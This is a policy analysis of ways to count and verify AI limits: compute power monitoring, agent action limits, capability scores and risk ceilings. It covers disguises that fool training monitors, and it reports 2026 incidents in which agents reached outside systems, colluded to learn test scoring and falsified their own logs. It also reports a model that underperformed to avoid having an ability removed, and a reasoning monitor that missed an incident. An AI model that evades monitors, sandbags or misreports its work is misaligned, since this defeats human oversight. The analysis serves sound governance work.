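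Disguises made training harder to detect in both studies. The hardest disguise to detect mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught only 43% of this training when it had no earlier examples of the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's software caught 48–88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update. The four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28–69%.

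An inspector can record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, without having to predict every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer-style work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the readings.

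The recordings used to set the alarm level are another weak point. When about 5% of Kimpson's were recordings of training, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A power meter for the whole building would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training in simulated five-minute readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best disguise they found hid the training in 73% of these readings. But the method caught 87% of the disguised runs over a full day, and in small tests the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for the same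 result. They have not tested the method on a real data centre, where some large batches of inference could produce a similar rhythm.

#### Limiting the links and repeating the work

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast servers send data to each other. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while servers that answer customers hardly need to communicate. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test with two servers, training sent about 100,000 times as much data between them as inference did. A limit of one megabyte per second allowed text, image and video generation but stopped the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading the model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so the rule would need an exception for that. Training methods that communicate less could make the limit less effective.

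Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the work. If they know the model, the input and the random numbers used to choose each word, the output is almost fully determined. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check that an answer came from the declared model, and can detect a heavily compressed substitute within 300 tokens. Amodo, the engineering company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot that combines the method with devices that record network traffic. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds an account of the chips' resources, because correct answers to customers don't show what else the chips did.

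### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks. These attempts are called rollouts, and producing them is inference. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generating rollouts took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time for each round of training. In their own tests, it took 49% and 58%. In one representative round in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, generating and judging answers took about 94% of the 413 seconds, and updating the model took about ten seconds.

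Suppose a company uses all 100,000 of its chips for reinforcement learning, with 90,000 generating attempts and 10,000 updating the model. A perfect detector would show that 90% of the chips were doing inference. The company would therefore comply with a rule that required 90% inference, even though it served no customers.

The AI Futures Project's rule avoids this mistake because it counts only inference for outside customers. But power readings can't show who the work is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a chip's activity looks very similar whether the same model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. An inspector has to trace the output to a customer and check that it doesn't return as training data.

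Repeating the work helps here because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so its attempts would not match the version that customers are supposed to be using. A company might still hide some attempts among the small differences that inspectors have to tolerate, while updating the model at a secret site. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that an inference-only rule might therefore barely slow reinforcement learning. As one remedy, it suggests that inspectors account for more than 95% of the computing at declared sites. That is probably feasible, but nobody had demonstrated a robust version when the post appeared.

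### Slowing research or limiting deployed AI

Weighted chip-hours, sorted by purpose, are the best of these units for limiting the speed of research. A government can use them to limit its own companies if it can put auditors inside them and punish false records. Rival governments could not verify a 5% research allowance, because power meter readings can, at best, rule out only hidden work above about 6% of capacity. They would do better to limit the links between servers and rerun samples of the declared work, though this would stop large conventional training runs more reliably than reinforcement learning.

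If the concern is the total amount of work that deployed AI does, as with unemployment or AI-run cyberattacks, the limit should be a ceiling on inference operations or weighted chip-hours. Reserving a minimum share of computing for customers instead sets a floor on that work. With a million H100s, each producing 1,000 tokens per second, a 70% minimum would put the equivalent of 14 million copies to work at 50 tokens per second, and the number would rise as the company bought more chips. Such a minimum can therefore slow the development of new models while speeding up the spread of existing ones. Neither the ceiling nor the minimum is much use against engineered pandemics, for which one copy may be enough.

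The number of copies could still serve as an early warning. A company might have to notify a regulator before it puts thousands of agents on one task. The trigger would be stated in chip-hours, so that using fewer, faster copies would make no difference. But the threshold would be hard to choose. On the assumptions used above, a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours would have covered the Navier–Stokes effort, which used 36,000, but missed the work on the Euler equations, which used about 200.

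## Counting what AI agents do

A limit on chip-hours treats an hour of writing poetry the same as an hour of hacking into a bank. A limit on actions could distinguish between them, because it counts what agents do to files, networks, money and people.

An agent makes a tool call each time it uses a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. The company studied each call separately because it had no reliable way to tell which calls belonged to the same piece of work. The tool call is a convenient unit for the company that sells the model, but someone drafting a limit can choose a different one.

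### What counts as one action?

Suppose an online shop tells its agent to refund everyone who bought a faulty lamp and to take the lamp off the website. The agent reads the order list, writes a script, runs it and edits the website. The script sends 10,000 network requests, and 400 of these issue refunds.

| Unit | Count | Who else could record it, besides the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 1 | Nobody |
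| Changes to the website's code | 1 | The service that stores the code |
| Tool calls | 4 | The company that provides the model |
| Payments | 400 | The payment company |
| Network requests | 10,000 | The network provider |

A limit of 100 tool calls an hour would not affect this agent. A limit of 100 network requests a minute would make the script take an hour and 40 minutes. Counting tool calls also encourages operators to have agents bundle their work into scripts, which lowers the count and makes the log less informative. Counting completed tasks is worse, since an operator can describe a month's work as one task.

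Payments are probably the best unit in this example if the worry is lost money, because the payment company has its own reasons to count them correctly. No unit in the table covers a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, since it can do that without using tools.

### Rates, budgets, lists and approvals

A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute or per day, which gives people time to notice a mistake. It has to cover all of an operator's agents together, or the operator can get around it by starting more agents. A budget caps the number of actions an agent may take on one task before it has to stop and ask for more. An operator can get more actions by splitting the task into several.

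A closed list names the actions an agent may take and forbids everything else. If the list grows every month, that is itself a warning sign. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track what they permit their AIs to do, and describes this as one of the easier ways to follow how automation affects human oversight.

The last option is to require a person's approval. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, so many of them were apparently still watching.

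Anthropic concludes that rules should not require approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but arithmetic supports it. A person who spends ten seconds approving each of 2,000 actions needs more than five and a half hours. Only 0.8% of the sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a rule that covered only irreversible actions would require 16 approvals, which would take less than three minutes.

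In early 2026, most agents still worked only briefly without a person. The median turn in Claude Code, from start to stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. But turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds.

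### Identifiers, logs and responsibility

An inspector can't count an action against anyone's limit without knowing which agent took it. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but customers who build their own agents send it separate requests that it can't reliably link. An identifier attached to every request would solve this. Chan and others assessed agent identifiers, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring, in a 2024 paper that Anthropic cites. Anthropic wants companies to work together on ways to link requests while protecting customers' privacy.

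Names that agents choose for themselves are a poor substitute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They initially mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Agents should also not be able to alter their own logs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. Operators may have reasons to alter logs too. Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, but a common format doesn't stop an operator from deleting entries. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the logs stay with the companies.

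One remedy is to send an auditor a fingerprint of the log every hour, which would expose any later change. To find actions that were never logged, the auditor would have to compare the log with records from banks, network providers and other outsiders.

The law also has to say who is responsible for an action. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Dividing responsibility among hundreds of agents would be impractical, but OpenAI ran all of them, so a rule could hold OpenAI responsible for everything they did.

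When a shop's agent runs on another company's model, the rule could count the agent's actions against the shop and record the model version, so that a regulator can notice faults that recur across customers. If an agent starts a helper agent, the helper's actions should count against the agent that started it. Otherwise, operators could lower their count by delegating work to helpers.

### Why totals say little about danger

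An AI agent's actions can cause harm more directly than chips or training runs can, but nearly all actions are harmless. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and the vast majority scored low. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or simulated.

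Weighting actions by severity depends on somebody's judgement. Claude gave retrieving patients' medical records an average risk score of 4.4 and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2, but a financial regulator might well reverse that order. The scores also can't be added up, because ten harmless status checks at 1 point each would count as much as one action at 10. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements.

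Setting a separate limit for each class of action avoids having to add different kinds of action together. START I had sublimits for heavy and mobile missiles within its total, and a rule for agents could allow unlimited file edits, cap payments at 50 a day and require approval for deleting customer records. Drafters would still have to use judgement to define the classes, but they would do so once, in public, instead of leaving it to software that scores each action.

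### What a limit would have registered in the 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during security tests. OpenAI was first, on July 21. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth.

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from each other. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

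The messages averaged fewer than 60 per agent over five days, so they probably would not have exceeded a rate limit on each agent. The first message would have exceeded a limit of zero on contact between agents, more than two days before the attack. A list of permitted tools would have missed the messages, because the agents sent them with permissions they already had for routine work.

Anthropic published numbered timelines of three runs in its September assessment, which show when each kind of limit would have taken effect:

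| Run | Actions in total | First known contact with outside systems | Serious harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | Action 30 | About action 1,395 |
| Internal research model | 1,329 | By action 597 | Action 772 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (one of four similar runs) | 2,074 | Action 1,816 | About action 1,841 |

A budget of 1,000 actions would have ended the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 runs before the serious harm, but not the internal model's run. A budget of 700 would have ended all three in time, but it would also have cut off more than 1,100 permitted actions in the Opus 4.7 run. In the fourth incident, a token budget did end the run, but only after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outsiders' systems. That model had tried to abandon the task eight times, so a rule that a person must answer such requests might have stopped it much sooner.

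A closed list of permitted destinations would have flagged the first outside contact in every run in the table. This would have left about 1,365 actions in which to intervene in the Mythos 5 run but only about 25 in the Opus run. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so 25 evenly spaced actions would take 7 to 25 minutes. A list therefore has to block forbidden contacts automatically, because a report read the next morning would be too late.

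Anthropic had not given the models such a list, and its instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. It also told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. The company discovered the incidents by searching old transcripts, and its first search missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported an incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a list of destinations would not have helped. To cover what the model did, a limit would have to name kinds of action, such as using a password that nobody had issued to the agent.

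### Work on AI research

AI agents' work on AI research may need a separate rule, because it can matter a great deal without directly harming anyone. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Both estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

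Two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, the age limit on research models and the cap on monthly risk, depend on auditors to decide which interactions count as AI research.

Even an honest company would have trouble applying the definition. Chan and colleagues include developing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results, in both safety research and research that makes models more capable. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code. Fixing a bug therefore counts if the code trains a model but not if it runs a shop, even if the fix is identical.

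Some evidence suggests that software can sort this kind of work fairly well when nobody is trying to disguise it. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model label what each session was for. Of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code, more than 90% showed code changes in automatic records. But those records only confirm that the code changed, and an auditor of AI research also has to know what the change was for.

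Suppose that 5% of a million interactions are AI research, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 92,500 interactions, of which 47,500 are mistakes. An auditor who knows the error rates can still calculate the true share of 5%. The classifier would be good enough for a yearly report on how much research AI does, but not for punishing a company over a particular interaction.

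A company trying to evade the rule could make the errors worse by giving the agent small pieces of a research task without the context. The agent's own account of its work can also mislead an auditor. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as a simulation.

Classifying actions by the agent's access would be safer. Every action by an agent that can reach the training code or the research chips would count as AI research, whatever the agent said it was doing. This rule would overcount, since such agents also do other work, such as writing meeting notes. But a company could lower its count only by keeping agents away from research, which is the purpose of the rule.

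Safety research would still need an exception. The AI Futures Project suggests letting AIs do it only within the share of computing reserved for published safety work. Auditors would then not have to separate safety work from capability work. The group also suggests using AIs as auditors, since a company can wipe their memories afterwards to protect its secrets.

### Company policy, domestic law and treaties

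Action limits work best as company policy, because a company's own software can block a tool call before it runs. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth, its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. The filter that blocks dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three.

Domestic law can require identifiers, logs and approvals, and can punish false records. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, which could cover how often companies let AI make high-stakes decisions and how often AIs subvert their instructions.

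Regulators could not read the raw logs. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models since August 2, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the unit responsible has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic's widest search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and a first automated scan left 9.2 million for Claude to review. If 36 people each read one of those a minute, they would need about two and a half working years. A regulator would do better to require reports on a few classes of severe action and check a sample.

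Rival governments would find action limits much harder to verify. Satellites can't detect a tool call, and the company that took the action holds most of the records. A government that wanted to help its companies cheat could show inspectors a clean log and keep the real one elsewhere. Inspectors could rerun a sample to confirm that the declared model produced the logged text, but this would not show that the log was complete.

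The Decoder reports that METR thinks outsiders investigating an incident need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. Few governments would give a rival that much access. The AI Futures Project considers auditors inside companies sufficient for domestic rules, but thinks an international agreement would also need hardware such as taps on network cables. It expects that settling on auditors would be harder for the United States and China together than for the US government alone.

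Each government can at least count what foreign AI agents do on its own networks and in its own banks. Agent identifiers would make it easier to count ordinary commercial activity, but an agent sent to attack a rival would not carry one.

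## Counting capability scores and estimated risk

Two models can take the same thousand actions in a month and still differ greatly in what they could do if asked. Testers try to measure this difference by giving each model a set of tasks and converting the results into a capability score. An agreement can limit that score or the estimated chance that a model causes a disaster. Both quantities measure the danger more directly than counts of chips or operations do, but they depend much more on who measures them.

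### How an ability becomes a number

The simplest score is the share of a test's tasks that a model gets right, but luck affects it. If a model would get 80% right in the long run, its score on a 100-task test will fall between about 72% and 88% in 19 cases out of 20. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either way takes about 6,000 tasks, far more than most people who write difficult tests can produce.

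Tests also become less useful as models improve. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't measure how much stronger the next model is.

Epoch AI's answer to this problem is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. It treats each model as having a single level of capability, C, and each test as having a difficulty, D. The share of a test that a model gets right is then roughly:

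p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability C equals a test's difficulty D gets half of it right. Software fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once, using models that have taken several tests to place those tests on a common scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

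The table shows what the formula gives for two invented tests, with a set at 0.1.

| Model's capability | Score on a test of difficulty 120 | Score on a test of difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 95% |

If one company reports 88% on the easier test and another reports 27% on the harder one, both models score 140 on the index, although they have no test in common. The easier test barely separates the two strongest models, while the harder one puts them seven points apart. So the index can keep distinguishing between strong models after individual tests become too easy, as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones.

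Writing an index value into law raises two problems. Adding new tests and models changes the fit, which can change the scores of old models, so the law would have to name a fixed edition of the index or accept that scores can change. A single number also hides a model's particular strengths. A model with exceptional knowledge of viruses and mediocre abilities elsewhere would get a middling score.

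The AI Futures Project suggests an index of this kind that focuses on risky abilities, especially AI research, and includes some private tests. It would use the scores mainly to adjust the shares of computing power that companies must reserve for customers and safety work. It also mentions allowing only models below a certain score to help with AI research, but considers this more complicated than its rule about nine-month-old models. The group thinks a fixed limit would have to be fairly high for a purely domestic rule to be feasible.

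METR uses a more intuitive measure, the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, that length was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, largely because METR had too few long tasks. METR had earlier found that this length doubled about every seven months, so the interval covered about two years of progress.

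The success rate in the definition matters just as much. If Opus 4.5 had to succeed 80% of the time, its task length fell to 27 minutes. A one-hour ceiling would have allowed the model at that success rate and forbidden it at the lower one.

### Yes-or-no thresholds in company frameworks

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. The companies could state these thresholds in terms of abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on abilities.

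A typical threshold is whether a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company runs tests, asks specialists to probe the model, and may compare how well people plan an attack with and without it. Senior staff then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and they must answer yes or no even when the evidence is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not concluded that the model did.

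OpenAI's framework has two levels, "high" and "critical". In the 2025 version, a model is critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It has since classed GPT-6 Astra as critical in cybersecurity, and customers can use the model. In practice, the critical level has triggered safeguards without limiting how capable models may be, and OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

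Companies can also change what happens at a threshold. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and made any delay depend partly on whether it was ahead in the race. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. It accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. That seems unfair, given the protections they have added, but a threshold that a company writes, applies and revises itself still gives its rivals little assurance.

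### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. A setup is the software around the model, which determines how the test is run, including what input the model receives, what it can save for later and how long it can run. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the higher score, so it was not the result of cheating. If a treaty had set a ceiling of 80% on this test, the model would have been legal under the standard setup and illegal under the adapted one.

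Scores from a standard setup are suited to comparing companies' models, because every model is tested the same way. A score from a setup adapted to the model is closer to what it can do when people who know it well get the most out of it. The adapted score matters more for a ceiling, because a thief or a customer could build a good setup too. But nobody can find the highest possible score, since someone may later think of a better setup. A workable counting rule would probably have to limit the testing effort, for example by taking the best result that a named team reaches in four weeks with a stated budget.

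Using only standard scores would be simpler and more lenient. Both companies' models would have stayed under the 80% ceiling, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Allowing for luck, a tester could not say whether Claude Fable 5.2 was above or below the ceiling.

Even an accurate score may not reflect useful ability. In November, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index. A limit based on the index would treat the two models the same. The 17-point gap is not precise either, because the tasks came from one organisation and had one set of graders, but a government worried about office jobs would learn more from it than from the index.

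Hand grading is slow, but a regulator that used models as graders instead might get inflated scores. The models in Epoch AI's study tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

### Pushing a score up or down

Companies normally want high scores. They can train a model on questions like those in a test, or on the test questions themselves if these have leaked, which raises the score more than the ability. They can also submit a different model from the one they sell. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it had released to the public ranked around 32nd. Keeping the questions private helps prevent training on the test, and checking the file's fingerprint reveals whether the model has been swapped.

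Once high scores bring restrictions, companies have an incentive to score low instead of high. A company can train its model to fail certain tests, or test it with poor tools and little time. A regulator could compare the results with the company's advertising, since a company that boasts of 95% to customers can't easily report 60% to the government. This check doesn't work for abilities that companies don't advertise, such as designing pathogens.

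The model may also underperform without anyone at the company wanting it to. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that models that did very well at arithmetic would have that ability removed. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, though no one had told it to do badly.

#### Finding hidden ability

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested ways to detect models that hide their abilities. One team built a set of models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Ordinary questioning failed when a model imitated a weaker one well enough, and examining the models' internal workings was also unreliable. Further training worked much better. A single correct example of the task was enough to restore the hidden performance, but the same training sometimes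 improved models that weren't hiding anything, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities.

That is a problem for a prosecutor, but less of a problem for a tester who only needs to know how capable the model is. It supports one safeguard that the AI Futures Project proposes, which is to train the model further before the test. This training needs correct examples, though, and testers may have none for a task that no person has yet managed.

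The group's other safeguard, an automated search of the company's research records, should be effective against a company that deliberately trains a model to underperform, because that training leaves code and logs. It would miss a model that underperforms on its own, because there would be no such project to find, so it is worth having both safeguards.

Lawmakers have started to treat hidden ability as an offence, or at least as an event to report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate, lists it among "adverse AI incidents", according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Such rules help only after somebody has noticed the hidden ability.

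### The score arrives after the model

Until a checkpoint exists, a developer can only forecast its score, for example from the scores of smaller models. Such forecasts are least reliable when ability jumps, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

Suppose a company under an 80% ceiling tests a checkpoint every two weeks and gets 74%, then 83%. The second checkpoint is an illegal file. The company can delete it, lock it away or train the ability out of it, but further training may bring the ability back. Under the American superintelligence bill by Sanders and Casar, as summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new federal agency would supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems. An inspector can watch a company delete a file but can't be sure it was the only copy.

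Raman and colleagues recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety. In this example, the parties could add a trigger below the ceiling, at which the company must stop and wait for an outside test. Scores from the two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ by 30 points, so the margin may have to be about that large. With an 80% ceiling, a company that uses the standard setup would have to stop at around 50%.

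### Bans on superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that define the forbidden system by what it can do, but neither definition contains a score.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and compared it to a rogue power stationed inside the country's data centres. The bill would also restrict precursors to such systems, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. It has little chance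 of becoming law, because individual members' bills rarely get enough parliamentary time or government support.

The British bill's definition is based on capability, so a system that could displace the authorities but never tried would presumably still be illegal. No one can test for that capability directly without letting the system try. Prosecutors would have to argue from other evidence, such as how well the system hacks computers or persuades people in experiments, and the definition sets no threshold for either.

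The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, compares AI with people. The sponsors' early summary was broader than the text they introduced three weeks later, as paraphrased by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act contains a third version.

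| Text | Comparison with people | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' early summary | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | None |
| Bill as introduced, in Stan's paraphrase | Beats them in most domains or tasks | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Matches or exceeds them across most domains | Can work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to get around human control |

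In the first two versions, a system also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people in other respects.

Small differences in wording could decide whether a model is banned. Suppose a model is better than people at 45 of 100 kinds of mental work, equal at 15 and worse at 40. It matches or exceeds people at 60, which is probably a "broad range" and certainly "most", but it beats them at only 45. The early summary would ban it and the introduced text would not. The result also depends on whether "people" means average adults or leading experts, and on who writes the list, since splitting mathematics into ten subjects would add nine items at which the model may well beat people.

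#### Six precursor traits

The bill would also ban AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

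- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The ban would cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

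The sponsors argue that the companies have admitted they don't fully understand or control what they are building, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. They point to the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own safety rules based on its own tolerance for risk, and that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

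Reason objects that the list of banned traits already covers systems in use. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. If that description is right, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

The list makes it hard to tell which systems the bill would still allow. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if someone asks for one, and an agent that edits its own instruction file arguably modifies its own functions. The sponsors could reply that they aim to stop today's strongest systems. Casar called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control", but also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors'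 worries, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

Another part of the bill has a much clearer boundary. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until the new department has staff and rules. Training compute is a poor measure of danger, but a company can work out in advance whether the pause would apply to its work.

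The traits would be easier to enforce if each came with a test and a level. For example, a law could define "greatly accelerate" as doubling the rate of improvement. Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. But METR has to compare many months of results, so a company might learn that it had broken the law long after doing so. Testing whether a model can complete a fixed set of research projects would be quicker, but it would bring back the difficulties with setups, luck and deliberate failure.

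Casar now wants a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The September bill uses that term once and does not define it.

### A ceiling on risk itself

All these scores are proxies for the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks the best regulation in principle would limit the risk of existential catastrophe directly, for example to roughly 1% per company per month. Existential catastrophes include human extinction and the permanent loss of human control to AI.

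Several outside assessors would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the risk of its operations over a coming period. The company's official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

Each company would make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans are safe enough. It might argue that a model is too weak to escape, that monitoring would catch an attempt, and that staff would shut the model down in time. The group expects companies would also need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to a data centre. The assessors would have to believe the company would follow those plans under pressure.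 The argument that a model is too weak to escape relies on capability scores, so any error in the scores carries over into the risk estimate.

#### Where 1% comes from

The group says it is highly uncertain and offers its figures only as an illustration. It assumes that getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work takes 1.5 years at full speed, with three companies at the frontier. It also assumes that racing through this period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

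Three companies for 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risk is the same in each and the risks are independent, a total of 40% requires a monthly risk r such that:

1 − (1 − r)^54 = 0.40

This gives r ≈ 0.94%. The same calculation for a 75% chance gives about 2.5%, so the ceiling would cut each company's monthly risk by more than half.

A monthly ceiling doesn't fix the total, however:

| Companies | Months | Total risk at 1% each per month |
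|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 4 | 18 | 52% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |

The last row matters because pacing is meant to take longer. If the rule lengthened the dangerous period by a year and every company used its full allowance, the total risk would be much closer to the 75% of an unrestricted race. The group expects less risk in the early months and would allow more than 1% in the worst ones, which makes the total even harder to predict. A fixed risk budget for the whole period, divided among the companies, would avoid this problem, but it would force a government to announce that it had accepted, say, a 40% chance of losing everything.

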